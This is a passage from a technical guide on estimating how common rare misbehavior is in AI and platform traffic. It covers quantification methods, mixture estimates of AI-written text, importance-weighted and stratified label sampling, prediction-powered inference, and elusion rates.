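In this field, the Rogan–Gladen correction, (q − f)/(r − f), is called *adjusted count*. It requires the recall r and false positive rate f to stay stable, which they do under prior probability shift. The estimate depends on the threshold, and some thresholds can make it very noisy. In 2008 Forman proposed *median sweep*, which calculates the adjusted count at every threshold where r − f is above one quarter and takes the median. Wu and Resnick note that the median has no theoretical justification here, although it has worked well on some real datasets.

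A team can also average the calibrated probabilities instead of counting flags, which requires a stable calibration curve. If only the prevalence has changed, the average moves just part of the way to the new value. An adjusted version corrects for this in the same way as the adjusted count:

θ = (a − a₋)/(a₊ − a₋)

Here a is the average score in the new data, and a₊ and a₋ are the average scores of the labeled true cases and the labeled harmless items. In the earlier example, true cases averaged 0.82 and harmless items 0.18, and the unadjusted estimate for traffic with a prevalence of 1% was 18.6%. The adjusted estimate is (0.1864 − 0.18)/0.64, or 1%. The adjustment is valid only if a₊ and a₋ stay the same in the new data.

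### Updating the scores and the prevalence together

The team could correct every score with the prior-odds formula from the previous section if it knew the new prevalence, which it could estimate by averaging the corrected scores. In 2002 Marco Saerens, Patrice Latinne and Christine Decaestecker proposed alternating between these two steps, which is an instance of the *expectation-maximization* (EM) algorithm.

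Let s_i be the score of item i, calibrated on data with prevalence θ₀, and let θ be the current estimate, which starts at θ₀. Each round has two steps:

1. Convert every score to a new probability p_i, using p_i/(1 − p_i) = s_i/(1 − s_i) × [θ/(1 − θ)] / [θ₀/(1 − θ₀)].
2. Replace θ with the average of all the p_i.

The rounds continue until θ stops changing. Suppose a classifier gives only scores of 0.9 and 0.1 and was calibrated on a set in which half the items were true cases. In 1,000 new items, 100 of them true cases, it gives 180 items a 0.9 and 820 a 0.1.

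| Round | Probability for a score of 0.9 | Probability for a score of 0.1 | New estimate of prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.100 | 24.4% |
| 2 | 0.744 | 0.035 | 16.2% |
| 3 | 0.636 | 0.021 | 13.2% |
| 4 | 0.577 | 0.017 | 11.7% |
| 5 | 0.545 | 0.015 | 11.0% |
| Limit | 0.500 | 0.012 | 10.0% |

The first estimate is the average of the scores, which is too high because the scores assume the old prevalence of 50%. Each later round recalculates every case's probability using the latest estimate, which lowers the probabilities and therefore their average, the next estimate. This continues until the estimate matches the average probability, at the true prevalence of 10%.

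The maximum likelihood estimate is the prevalence that makes the observed scores most probable. Tasche shows that under prior probability shift, no unbiased method has a smaller variance than this estimate in large samples, provided the team knows the distribution of scores in each class exactly.

The EM method also requires scores that were well calibrated on the old data. If the classifier in the example were overconfident, giving the same items 0.99 and 0.01 instead of 0.9 and 0.1, the rounds would end at an estimate of 17.3%, even though the traffic and the classifier's ranking were unchanged.

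### Matching the mix of scores

Mixture matching uses the scores without treating them as probabilities. The team sorts the scores into bins and finds what share of labeled true cases and what share of labeled harmless items fall into each bin. The scores in new traffic should be a mixture of these two distributions, so the team looks for the prevalence whose mixture comes closest to the observed scores. The next table shows an imaginary classifier with three bins.

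| | Low scores | Middle scores | High scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled true cases | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Labeled harmless items | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Mixture at a prevalence of 5% | 76.5% | 15.75% | 7.75% |
| Mixture at a prevalence of 10% | 73% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Mixture at a prevalence of 20% | 66% | 18% | 16% |
| New traffic | 73% | 16.5% | 10.5% |

Here the mixture at 10% fits exactly. Real data never fit exactly, so a method needs a measure of distance between two distributions. Versions of mixture matching differ in this measure and in how they choose the bins.

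The method doesn't need calibrated scores because the bins could have any labels. If the classifier's developer replaces every score with its square and the team squares the bin boundaries too, the same items fall into the same bins and the estimate doesn't change. The scores don't have to rank items correctly either. Span-01 scored most prompt injections below harmless prompts, but it would be usable because its scores still separate the two classes. The method does require that the same version of the classifier score the labeled and unlabeled items, and that each class have the same distribution of scores in both sets.

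Igiraneza and colleagues tested distorted scores by adding a constant of up to 5 to the log-odds of every score. Adding 5 turns a score of 0.5 into 0.993. This did not change the ranking. With bins of equal width, most items ended up in the top bin, so prevalence estimates became less accurate and their intervals contained the true prevalence less often. When the boundaries were chosen so that each bin held the same number of labeled items, the distortion did not affect the estimates or their intervals.

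If the classifier gives at least three different scores, the new data can also fail to fit any mixture of the two classes' old score distributions. For example, if 25% of new traffic got middle scores and 5% got high ones, the middle bin in the table would imply a prevalence of 67% and the high bin a prevalence of zero. This would show that the score distribution of at least one class had changed. A good fit doesn't prove that both distributions stayed the same, because other changes can also produce scores that look like a mixture.

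### Damped and amplified changes

Suppose that in last month's labeled sample, 10% of messages were attempts at fraud, and the classifier flagged 80% of those and 10% of the rest. It therefore flagged 17% of all messages. Fraud attempts made up 47% of the flagged messages and 2.4% of the unflagged ones. This month the classifier flags 24% of messages.

If the calibration curve is stable, 47% of flagged messages and 2.4% of unflagged ones are still fraudulent, so the prevalence is 0.24 × 47% + 0.76 × 2.4%, or about 13%. If the score distributions within each class are stable instead, the adjusted count gives (24% − 10%)/(80% − 10%), or 20%. The estimated rise in fraud is therefore about 3 percentage points under the first assumption and 10 under the second.

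The ratio between the two estimates depends on how well the classifier separates the classes. Let D again be the difference between the average calibrated probability of true cases and that of harmless items, about 0.31 here. Suppose the average probability in the traffic rises by 3.1 points. If the calibration curve is stable, prevalence also rose by 3.1 points. If the score distributions are stable instead, prevalence rose by 3.1/D, or about 10 points, because the average moves only D times as much as prevalence. D is below 1 for any imperfect classifier, so wrongly assuming a stable curve makes changes in prevalence look too small, wrongly assuming stable distributions makes them look too large, and both errors grow as the classifier gets weaker.

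Wu and Resnick's simulations show the size of both errors. Half of the simulations kept each class's score distribution the same between the partly labeled base data and the unlabeled target data, and the other half kept the calibration curve the same.

| Held fixed in the simulation | Classifier | Prevalence, base → target | Estimate assuming stable distributions | Estimate assuming a stable curve |
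|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score distributions | strong | 20.0% → 60.0% | 60.2% | 52.6% |
| Score distributions | weak | 20.0% → 60.0% | 60.5% | 23.9% |
| Calibration curve | strong | 23.1% → 59.7% | 63.1% | 58.2% |
| Calibration curve | weak | 31.2% → 33.4% | 98.0% | 33.3% |

Even the weak classifier gave an accurate estimate when the assumption was right. When the assumption was wrong, the strong classifier was off by 3 to 7 points. The weak one either missed nearly the whole change or showed a rise of 67 points when the true rise was 2. In that last case, the 95% interval ran from 92% to 100%, while the true value was 33.4%. Such intervals account for chance in drawing and labeling items, but not for a wrong assumption.

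### Toxic comments through 2022

Wu and Resnick then applied both assumptions to comments on news stories. They had crowdworkers label about 1,150 comments from each of three platforms, all posted in August 2021, and used the majority verdict of five workers for each comment. For each week of 2022, they scored new comments with Perspective API and estimated the share that the workers would have called toxic. They used the same number of comments per story from each platform, so that a controversial story couldn't count for more on one platform than on another.

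In the yearly estimates given earlier, YouTube was the most toxic platform, followed by Twitter/X and then Reddit. YouTube was consistently highest, but the order of the other two depended on what was assumed to be stable. Toward the end of 2022, Twitter/X was less toxic than Reddit if score distributions were stable, but more toxic if the calibration curve was stable. Chance errors were small compared with the effect of this assumption, so collecting more unlabeled comments would not have settled the order.

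### How the methods perform in tests

The largest comparison, *A Comparative Evaluation of Quantification Methods* (Schumacher, Strohmaier and Lemmerich, 2021), covers 24 methods on 40 datasets in more than five million runs, with prevalence varied in both the training and the test data. No method was best everywhere. With two classes, median sweep and DyS, a form of mixture matching, were among the best on average, and tuning the underlying classifiers made little difference. Igiraneza and colleagues, who also looked at the width of the intervals, found that stronger classifiers did help.

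The LeQua competitions let research teams test their methods on the same data. For the two-class task in 2022, Esuli and colleagues provided 5,000 labeled Amazon reviews and 5,000 test samples of 250 reviews each. They chose each sample's share of positive reviews at random between 0 and 100%. The EM method performed best, according to González and colleagues, and DyS also did particularly well, according to Kloos and colleagues, but nobody entered median sweep.

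In these tests, the organizers changed the prevalence by randomly drawing more or fewer items from each class. This creates prior probability shift, which gave an advantage to methods that assume it. González and colleagues therefore tested six methods under other kinds of shift as well, using Amazon reviews of books and electronics. Each method learned from 5,000 labeled reviews and estimated the share of positive ones in samples of 500. The table shows each method's average error in percentage points across both directions of each change. In the last column, the methods learned from reviews of one product type and were tested on the other, with half of the reviews positive in both.

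| Method | What must be stable | Error when prevalence changes by 50 points | Error when only the product changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify and count | nothing, but errors must cancel | 17 | 9 |
| Adjusted count | score distributions | 9 | 12 |
| Average probability | calibration curve | 16 | 6 |
| Adjusted average | score distributions | 4 | 10 |
| Mixture matching (DyS) | score distributions | 3 | 15 |
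| EM | score distributions | 3 | 16 |

The two most accurate methods in the third column are the least accurate in the last. The average probability did best there partly because the prevalence hadn't changed, which favors estimates that stay close to the old value. Reporting the old prevalence without looking at the new reviews would have produced no error. When González and colleagues changed the product mix by half and the prevalence by 25 points, the average probability was off by about 11 points, while the four methods that assume stable score distributions were off by 2.5 to 3 points.

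The adjusted count had some very large errors, mostly when only 2% of the training reviews belonged to one of the classes. In 46 of its 100 worst cases, the estimate of r − f was below 0.05, so dividing by it greatly magnified small errors. Other teams risk the same problem if they measure recall on only a few known cases.

When González and colleagues changed only the number of positive book reviews, as in the phishing example, the methods that correct for prior probability shift gave worse estimates. Classify-and-count and the average probability did better than under ordinary prior probability shift, but only because two errors partly canceled. González and colleagues conclude that correction can make estimates worse when the score distributions have changed, and that there is no reliable general way to tell which type of shift has occurred.

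Igiraneza and colleagues studied whether the intervals around such estimates can be trusted. Their method, a Bayesian form of mixture matching, estimates the two score distributions and the prevalence together, so uncertainty about the distributions widens the interval. They compared it with eleven other methods on simulated data, HIV antibody data, product and film reviews, and data from the LeQua competitions of 2022 and 2024. Among the methods whose 90% intervals contained the true prevalence often enough, theirs usually had the narrowest intervals. The EM method came second, though its average error was often smaller than theirs.

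The new method had this advantage when the classifier's area under the ROC curve was at least 0.86 and the labeled set was more than half as large as the unlabeled one. A company with 1,000 labels and a million transcripts falls far short of that ratio. Igiraneza and colleagues changed the prevalence by sampling from each class separately, so their results don't show how often the intervals would contain the true prevalence under another type of shift.

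These benchmarks provide little evidence about rare misbehavior. The lowest nonzero prevalence that Schumacher and colleagues tested was 1%. At a prevalence of 0.1%, most samples of 250 items, the size used in LeQua, would contain no true cases. An average error of 3 percentage points is good when half of the items are true cases, but it is thirty times a prevalence of 0.1%.

### Estimating how much text AI has written

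Mixture estimates have worked well for AI-written text, which is common enough to measure this way. Detectors of such text often misclassify individual documents. In *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024) used a mixture estimate to study peer reviews at AI conferences without classifying individual reviews.

They started with reviews written before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and had an LLM write further reviews from the same papers and instructions. For each adjective t, they counted the share of human sentences that contain it, p(t), and the share of AI sentences that do, q(t). Treating adjectives as independent, they multiplied these shares to get the probability of a sentence's adjectives if a person wrote it, P(x), and if an LLM did, Q(x). If a share α of the sentences comes from an LLM, the probability of sentence x is

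(1 − α)P(x) + αQ(x)

and the estimate is the α that makes all the sentences together most probable. An imaginary case with one word shows the principle. If "commendable" appears in 0.1% of human sentences and 3% of AI sentences, and in 0.39% of this year's, α is (0.39 − 0.1)/(3 − 0.1), or 10%. No single sentence with the word needs to be identified as AI-written.

Liang and colleagues first tested the method on mixtures they had made, containing 0 to 25% AI text. Its error was below 1.8 percentage points on reviews from the conference whose reviews it was trained on, and below 2.4 points on reviews from two other conferences. On the same mixtures, the best of three detectors had errors of 6.2 and 11.2 points. The table shows the estimates for real reviews.

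| Conference | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 1.6% | 10.6% |
| NeurIPS | 1.9% | 9.1% |
| CoRL | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| EMNLP | no data | 16.9% |

Reviews for the Nature family of journals showed no significant rise. The estimates for older reviews are close to zero, which is a strong check because nobody could have used ChatGPT for them. The figures refer to sentences that an LLM wrote or substantially changed, so ICLR's 10.6% is not the share of reviewers who let ChatGPT write their reviews. A reviewer may have written an outline and had it expanded. Having ChatGPT correct only spelling and grammar raised the estimate slightly.

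Other researchers have since applied the same approach to US grant proposals (*The Rise of Large Language Models*, 2026) and scientific papers (Zheng, Hong and colleagues, *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era*, 2026). A related method estimates LLM use from words that suddenly became common, such as "delve". According to *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), Kobak and colleagues concluded from 15 million PubMed abstracts that LLMs had helped write at least 13.5% of those published in 2024.

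These estimates assume that human writing has the same word frequencies in the reference texts and in the texts under study. Wu and Yao (2026), in *AI evaluation may bias perceptions*, tested this with journal abstracts from 2021, when the true share of ChatGPT text was zero. They divided publications into 234 groups by country and field, and first used a single set of word frequencies for all groups. Ordinary differences in style produced an estimated AI share of 4.4% on average. The estimate ranged from 0–1% for countries such as Russia to 9% for the United States, and it was below 1% in mathematics and physics but 17% in economics and management.

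When Wu and Yao calculated separate word frequencies for each group, the standard deviation of the estimates across groups fell from 5.2 percentage points to 1.6. The average estimate stayed at 4 to 5%, so an estimate of that size is not evidence that anyone used AI. Compared with the separate frequencies, the single set overestimated AI use in 2025 publications most in the United States, the United Kingdom and other English-speaking countries, and underestimated it in Russia, Brazil and Japan.

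Using separate frequencies doesn't prevent errors caused by changes over time. Liang and colleagues say that new topics and new reviewers can cause errors, and they advise using the LLM that people most likely used when writing the texts. If people also pick up words from the AI text they read, human writing will become more like the AI reference text, and we can't measure that change using texts collected before 2022.

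### What only new labels can show

Unlabeled data can't show which assumption is right. In the fraud example, where flags rose from 17% to 24% of messages, assuming a stable calibration curve gave a prevalence estimate of 13%, while assuming stable score distributions gave 20%. Fraud may also have stayed at 10% while harmless messages changed, for instance because customers had started asking about a scam in the news. A rise in the false positive rate from 10% to 17.8% would then be enough to produce the same 24% flag rate.

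More detailed scores narrow the possibilities only a little. If no mixture of the earlier score distributions for misbehavior and for other cases fits the new scores, a team can conclude that those distributions have changed. But a team can never tell from scores alone that the calibration curve has changed, because an unchanged curve is compatible with any distribution of the scores it covers.

Wu and Resnick propose a partial check with two independent classifiers. The team uses each classifier to estimate the prevalence under both assumptions, then prefers the assumption under which the two estimates agree. In their simulations with fixed score distributions, the estimates from the strong and weak classifiers differed by 0.3 points under the right assumption and by almost 29 points under the wrong one. The gap is large under the wrong assumption because the weak classifier's estimate understates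 the change in prevalence much more than the strong classifier's does.

For the same reason, two classifiers that separate the classes equally well can give the same wrong estimate. If both have a D of 0.3 and prevalence rises from 10% to 20%, both will give an estimate of 13% when the curve is assumed to be stable. Classifiers trained on similar data may also miss the same new kind of misbehavior. Disagreement too large to be due to chance is therefore a useful warning, but agreement is much weaker evidence that the estimates are right.

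Perspective API changed in May 2022, which let Wu and Resnick run a test of this kind on real data, with the old and new versions serving as two classifiers. When they assumed stable score distributions, estimated toxicity dropped sharply on all three platforms as soon as the new version arrived, but when they assumed a stable calibration curve, it barely changed. Comments are unlikely to have become much less toxic at that moment, so the drop is evidence against stable score distributions. The steadiness of the other estimate is weaker evidence for a stable calibration curve, because that method damps changes and would look steady even if its assumption were wrong.

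A small number of new labels can be far more informative. In the fraud example, 67% of the flagged messages are true cases if the score distributions are stable, 47% if the calibration curve is stable, and 33% if only harmless messages have changed. Reviewing 100 randomly chosen flagged messages estimates the share of true cases with a standard error of about 5 percentage points, which is usually enough to tell these three explanations apart. Wu and Resnick similarly suggest labeling a second sample from one of the later datasets to see which properties have stayed the same.

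Concept shift always requires new labels. González and colleagues knew of no quantification method designed for it, and didn't expect one to cope with arbitrary changes in what the classes mean. If a new model misbehaves in a way that gets low scores, the flag rate and the share of true cases among flagged items can both stay the same. The team would find the change only by labeling some of the transcripts that the classifier did not flag.

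## How can the same scores help to measure prevalence?

If a team labels 5,000 transcripts picked at random from traffic with a prevalence of 0.1%, about five will be true cases, and with five cases the 95% interval for the prevalence runs from 0.03% to 0.23%. The team can instead use classifier scores to label more of the items that are likely to be true cases. True cases will then be far more common in the sample than in the traffic, but the team can correct for this exactly because it set each item's probability of being sampled.

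### Weighting labels by the chance of selection

The team uses the score to give each item i a probability π_i of entering the sample. Reviewers then label the sampled items without seeing the scores, with y_i = 1 for a true case and y_i = 0 for a harmless item. The estimated number of true cases in the whole population is

T̂ = Σ y_i/π_i

where the sum runs over the sampled items. A true case with a 1 in 20 chance of selection counts as 20 cases, because for each such case in the sample there are on average 19 others outside it. Dividing T̂ by the number of items in the population gives the prevalence.

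Item i adds y_i/π_i to the sum with probability π_i and adds nothing otherwise. Its average contribution over all possible samples is therefore π_i × y_i/π_i, or y_i, and these averages add up to the true number of cases. Because the probabilities cancel, the estimate is unbiased even if the classifier ranks harmless items above true cases. This is called the *Horvitz–Thompson estimator*, and it was published in 1952.

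The older *Hansen–Hurwitz estimator* works the same way for a sample drawn one item at a time, where the same item can come up twice. If each draw picks item i with probability p_i, the estimate is the average of y_i/p_i over the m draws. Its variance shows what a bad score costs:

Var(T̂) = (1/m) × [Σ 1/p_i − T²]

Here the sum runs over all T true cases in the population. A true case with a low score has a small p_i, so it adds a large 1/p_i to the variance. A bad score therefore makes the estimate less precise without biasing it.

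This works only if the team knows every item's probability of being sampled and none of those probabilities is zero. If the team never samples items that score below 0.1, the true cases among them add nothing to the estimate, and weighting can't correct for that. Leipus (2026), in *Estimation of Rare Event Prevalence in Online Platforms*, notes that platforms often oversample suspicious items on purpose, and that the share of true cases in such a sample can differ from the prevalence by orders of magnitude. The team can't correct for this oversampling without a record of the probabilities.

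### An example with two groups

The simplest design divides the items into two groups by score and samples each group at a different rate. Suppose a company has 1,000,000 transcripts and can label 5,000.

| | Top 10,000 by score | Other 990,000 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcripts labeled | 500 | 4,500 | 5,000 |
| Chance of selection | 1 in 20 | 1 in 220 | |
| True cases found | 50 | 2 | 52 |
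| Estimated true cases | 1,000 | 440 | 1,440 |
| Standard error | 131 | 310 | 337 |

The estimated prevalence is 0.144%. Without weights, the estimate would be 52 cases out of 5,000 labels, or 1.04%, which is about seven times as high. Counting only the top group would miss 440 of the 1,440 cases, or 31%.

The low-score group accounts for about 85% of the variance, even though it received 90% of the labels. Its estimate depends on two transcripts that count as 220 cases each, so finding one more or one fewer would change the estimated total by 15%. An exact 95% interval for the low-score group alone runs from about 50 to 1,590 cases.

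If the 4,500 labels had included no true cases, the estimate for the low group would be zero, but the group could still contain hundreds. When a share p of the group are true cases, the chance of finding none in n random labels is (1 − p)^n. This chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so the 95% upper limit on the share is about 3/n when n random labels include no true cases. This is called the *rule of three*. Here the limit is 3/4,500, or 0.067%, which allows for up to 660 true cases among the 990,000. To lower the limit to 100 cases, the company would need 29,700 random labels with no true cases.

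Software that calculates the usual interval from the standard error would not account for this. If reviewers found no cases in the low group's sample, the software would set that group's standard error to zero and report a total of 1,000 cases, give or take 256. If the low group really contains 440 cases, reviewers will find none in about one sample in seven, and the reported interval will then usually exclude the true total of 1,440. A company that finds few or no cases in the low group should therefore use an exact interval for that group.

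Mistakes by reviewers also matter most in the low group. If a reviewer wrongly labels one harmless transcript in that group as misbehavior, the estimate rises by 220 cases. This is easy to prevent, because a second person can check the few transcripts labeled as misbehavior. Missed cases are harder to prevent, since someone would have to reread thousands of transcripts to find them. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes a *prevalence effect*, in which the rarity of a target distorts people's judgment of whether they are seeing one. In the low group, reviewers would see one true case in about 2,250 transcripts. Mixing the two groups makes true cases less rare for reviewers and hides which group each transcript came from.

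### Where to spend the labels

The estimate is more precise when 4,500 of the 5,000 labels go to the low group, even though almost all of its transcripts are harmless. With the numbers reversed, 4,500 labels in the top group and 500 in the low group, the standard error would be 934 cases. That is nearly three times as large as with the original split, and larger than the 535 cases for a simple random sample of 5,000. Usually none of the 500 transcripts labeled in the low group would show misbehavior, and a single one that did would count as 1,980 cases.

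The allocation that minimizes the variance, called *Neyman allocation*, gives each group a number of labels proportional to N√(p(1 − p)), where N is the group's size and p its share of true cases. In the example, this gives about 630 labels to the top group and 4,370 to the low group, close to what the company did. Sampling the two groups separately saves many labels, since a simple random sample would need about 12,500 to reach the same standard error of 337.

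The company doesn't know p, so it must estimate it from a small first sample. In the low group, that sample will probably contain no true cases, and Neyman allocation would then assign the group no further labels. Walenz, Sintos and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Sample*, avoid this by guaranteeing every group a minimum number of labels. They also use software to choose the boundaries between groups, and they use the scores only to rank items. An uncalibrated score therefore works as well as a calibrated one that gives the same ranking. With a poor classifier, the team needs more labels for the same precision. A team can also vary the chance of selection within each group. *Label-Efficient Monitoring of Classification Models via Stratified Importance Sampling* (2026) proves that, under mild conditions, combining this with grouping gives a smaller average squared error than either technique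 alone.

The savings depend on how many true cases the classifier leaves in the low group. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026) measured this on Twitter in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*. They collected all 375 million public tweets from one day in September 2022. Trained native speakers labeled representative samples totaling 540,000 tweets. On average across eight languages, 0.29% of tweets were hateful, and about half of the hateful ones were in the 3.2% with the highest scores. If a team divided the tweets at that point and used Neyman allocation, it would need about a third fewer labels than with simple random sampling. The company in the example saved more, 60%, because its classifier put 69% of the cases in the top 1%.

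### Pinterest's daily measurement

Pinterest has used this kind of sampling every day for over a year. Dobi and colleagues give each post j a sampling weight based on its number of views that day, C_j, and a risk score, s_j, from the models that Pinterest uses to enforce its rules:

w_j = C_j^ν × (s_j^γ + ε)

The chance of drawing a post is its weight divided by the sum of all weights. The exponents ν and γ control how strongly views and scores affect this chance, and Pinterest sets both to 1. The small constant ε keeps every post's chance above zero. New posts without a score get the day's median score, so the sample can include them.

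To draw the sample, the software generates a random number U between 0 and 1 for each post, calculates −ln(U)/w_j and keeps the m posts with the smallest results. Posts with larger weights tend to get smaller results. This takes one pass through tens of millions of posts, and only m of them have to be kept in memory.

An LLM then labels the sampled posts according to the written policy. The risk score plays no part in the label, so changing the threshold at which Pinterest removes posts doesn't change how the LLM labels them. The estimated share of views that went to violating posts is

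θ̂ = Σ (C_j Y_j/p_j) / Σ (C_j/p_j)

where Y_j is the label, p_j is the chance of drawing the post, and both sums run over the sampled posts. With Pinterest's settings, the views cancel, and each post counts in proportion to 1/(s_j + ε). A violating post with a score of 0.01 therefore counts about 80 times as much as one with a score of 0.8. The same sample also gives estimates for each country, each part of the app and each age of content, because Pinterest stores how many of a post's views came from each.

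In three policy areas, violations were 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 times as common in samples drawn using the risk score as in samples drawn by views alone. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, Pinterest can detect a change of 5% to 6.5% in prevalence from one week to the next, assuming, as a best case, that errors on different days are independent. The company keeps its prevalence figures confidential, so outsiders cannot compare them with other measurements.

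Dobi and colleagues tested the effect of making the risk score worse. They simulated 300,000 posts, 0.5% of which were violating, and drew 10,000 labels 500 times for each version of the score.

| Risk score | Violations in the sample | Bias, relative to the true prevalence | Width of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.9% | −0.2% | 1.00 |
| Moderately degraded | 1.2% | 0.0% | 1.27 |
| Severely degraded | 0.8% | +0.2% | 1.63 |

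The bias stayed below 0.3%, within the simulation's chance error, while the intervals became up to 63% wider, as the derivation predicts. When Pinterest replaces a risk model, it samples with both the old and the new scores as a check, because the two estimates should agree apart from chance error.

Relying too heavily on a good score can make the estimates less precise. In the simulation, raising γ from 0 to 1 made the intervals about 46% narrower, and raising it to 2 narrowed them by roughly another 15%. At γ = 4, violations made up 20% of the sample, but the intervals were 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1. With γ = 1, a post that scores 0.9 is nine times as likely to enter the sample as one that scores 0.1 and has the same number of views. With γ = 4, it is 6,561 times as likely. The few low-scoring posts that still enter the sample then get very large weights and dominate every estimate.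 By a standard measure, the effective sample size of the 10,000 labels is then only about 100. Dobi and colleagues recommend using the smallest γ that yields enough violations.

These simulations assume correct labels. Weighting corrects for how Pinterest chooses posts, but not for bias from the LLM's false positives and misses. The labels also depend on which LLM Pinterest uses. In one policy area, Gemini 3.1 Pro's recall was 4 percentage points higher than that of a single human reviewer, while Claude Opus 4.6's was 14 points lower. Switching from Gemini to Claude would therefore lower recall by 18 points, even if what users saw stayed the same. According to Dobi and colleagues, label quality and changes in topics cause more of the day-to-day variation than sampling does in many policy areas, so labeling more posts wouldn't make the trend much more reliable.

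### Prediction-powered inference

Pinterest uses scores to choose which posts to label. Prediction-powered inference, which came up earlier as an alternative to the Rogan–Gladen correction, chooses the items to label at random and uses the scores afterwards. Let f_i be the classifier's output for item i, which can be a flag (0 or 1) or a score. With N items in total and n labeled ones, the estimate is

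θ̂ = (1/N) Σ f_j + (1/n) Σ (y_i − f_i)

The first sum runs over all items and the second over the labeled ones, so the second term corrects the average score for the errors found in the sample.

This estimate is unbiased for any classifier, because the labeled items are a random sample of the traffic. On average, their scores match those of the whole traffic, so the f terms cancel and only the true share remains. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that survey statisticians already knew this method as the *difference estimator*, and that PPI++, the version that multiplies the scores by a fitted number λ, is their *generalized regression estimator*.

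When misbehavior is rare, choosing which items to label works much better than adjusting the estimate afterwards. The table compares the methods on the million transcripts from the two-group example, assuming the true number of cases is 1,440. Each method uses 5,000 labels, and the classifier's only output is whether a transcript is in the top 10,000.

| Method | Standard error, in cases |
|---|---|
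| Prediction-powered inference | 1,365 |
| Random sample, ignoring the classifier | 535 |
| PPI++ with the best λ | 516 |
| Two groups, 500 and 4,500 labels | 337 |

In a random sample, only about 50 of the 5,000 labels fall in the top group, so the estimated number of cases there has a standard error of about 420. With 500 labels in that group, the standard error would be 131. PPI++ uses the exact size of the top group, but it can't make up for having so few labels there.

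A team can estimate beforehand how much PPI++ would help. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) shows that when unlabeled items far outnumber labeled ones, PPI++ reduces the number of labels needed by a fraction of about R², the squared correlation between the classifier's output and the truth. When the output is a flag and misbehavior is rare, R² is approximately recall times precision. In the example, recall is 69% and precision is 10%, so PPI++ reduces the number of labels needed by about 7%. It would halve the number if recall and precision were both about 71%.

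With few labels, PPI++ can be worse than ignoring the classifier, because it estimates λ from the same small sample. Mani and colleagues derive when this happens for a version that splits the labels in half and uses each half to choose λ for the other. For rare cases, their condition implies that PPI++ does harm if each half contains, on average, less than about one true case that the classifier flagged. At a prevalence of 0.1% and a recall of 90%, that means any sample of fewer than about 2,200 labels. The more common version, which doesn't split the labels, always gives a narrower interval than the labels alone would, even when its estimate is less accurate. In a test with 20 labels on protein data, its 95% intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time.

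PPI++ also needs new labels whenever the company changes the model it monitors. Fiedler explains that this is because the method's correction depends on that model's outputs.

Prediction-powered inference saves more when what it measures is common or when unlabeled data cost little. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) uses it to limit the chance that an AI system will fail in a way that testers haven't seen yet. At a tolerance of 0.1, testers needed 896 correct labels on average, compared with 3,045 when they labeled every session. But they had to run 8,943 test sessions instead of 3,045, so the method saves money only if a label costs considerably more than a session.

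### Combining both methods on rare fraud

A team can also use the scores both to choose which items to label and to adjust the estimate. It then takes the average score over all items and adds the errors of the labeled ones, each divided by its chance of selection. *Pro-Active Inference* (Wu, Nair and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method of this kind that chooses one item at a time, favors those the classifier is least certain about, and usually updates the classifier after each label.

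They tested it on eight datasets, including one of 142,404 credit card transactions, of which 223 (0.16%) were fraudulent. When 2.5% of the transactions (about 3,560) were labeled, the 95% intervals contained the true share of fraud much less than 95% of the time.

| How the method chose transactions | Intervals containing the true share |
|---|---|
| By score, Pro-Active Inference | 64.6% |
| By score, two related methods | 63.4% and 82.0% |
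| At random, with or without prediction-powered inference | 92.1% |

Wu and colleagues suspect that this is partly due to frauds that the classifier wrongly scored as very unlikely. It gave 39 of the 223 frauds a probability below 1%, so these could have a low chance of selection and a large weight. A sample without any of them gives an estimate that is too low, and its standard error is also too small because the sample contains no evidence of such frauds. The same thing happens in the two-group example when reviewers find no cases in the low group. The weights still make the estimate correct on average over many samples, but a company has only one sample, and the interval calculated from it may be far too narrow.

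On the seven other datasets, where the outcomes were more common, the intervals were reliable. Pro-Active Inference was more precise than random sampling on five of them and less precise on two, so using the score does not guarantee a more precise estimate even when outcomes are more common. For rare misbehavior, a company would be safer dividing cases into a few fixed groups by score, labeling many cases in the lowest-scoring group, and computing an exact interval for that group.

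### Sampling the discarded pile

Lawyers have a similar problem when they must hand over all relevant documents in a lawsuit. Software ranks perhaps a million emails, and the lawyers read only those at the top. Walenz and colleagues use this kind of search as an example where counting the relevant documents may require people to label them, because the definition of "relevant" can be specific to the lawsuit.

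To find out what they missed, lawyers draw a random sample from the discarded pile and read it. They call the share of relevant documents in this sample the *elusion rate*, e. If they found F relevant documents and discarded D, they have missed about eD, so

recall ≈ F/(F + eD)

Suppose they found 20,000 relevant emails, discarded 900,000, and then found 6 relevant ones in a sample of 1,500 discarded emails. The elusion rate is 0.4%, so they missed about 3,600 relevant emails, and recall is about 85%. If they had found only 2,000 relevant emails, the same elusion rate would mean a recall of about 36%. A low elusion rate is therefore not enough to show that a search was thorough.

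A company can check its safety classifier in the same way. In the earlier example of a million agent transcripts, reviewers who read all 10,890 flagged transcripts would confirm 900 cases, and another 100 would remain among the 989,110 unflagged ones. A random sample of 5,000 unflagged transcripts would contain none of those 100 cases about 60% of the time. If the sample contained none, the company could conclude from the rule of three only that it had missed at most about 590 cases, and that its recall was at least 60%. The true recall is 90%, but showing that would take many more labels.

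### Confirmed finds as a lower bound

Companies can't calculate prevalence from the many human labels they already have from ranked review queues. Transcripts below the cut-off have no chance of being reviewed, so no set of weights can make the labels represent all traffic. If reviewers read the top 1,000 of a million transcripts and confirm 600 cases, the precision at the top of the queue is 60%, but the share of true cases among the other 999,000 is still unknown.

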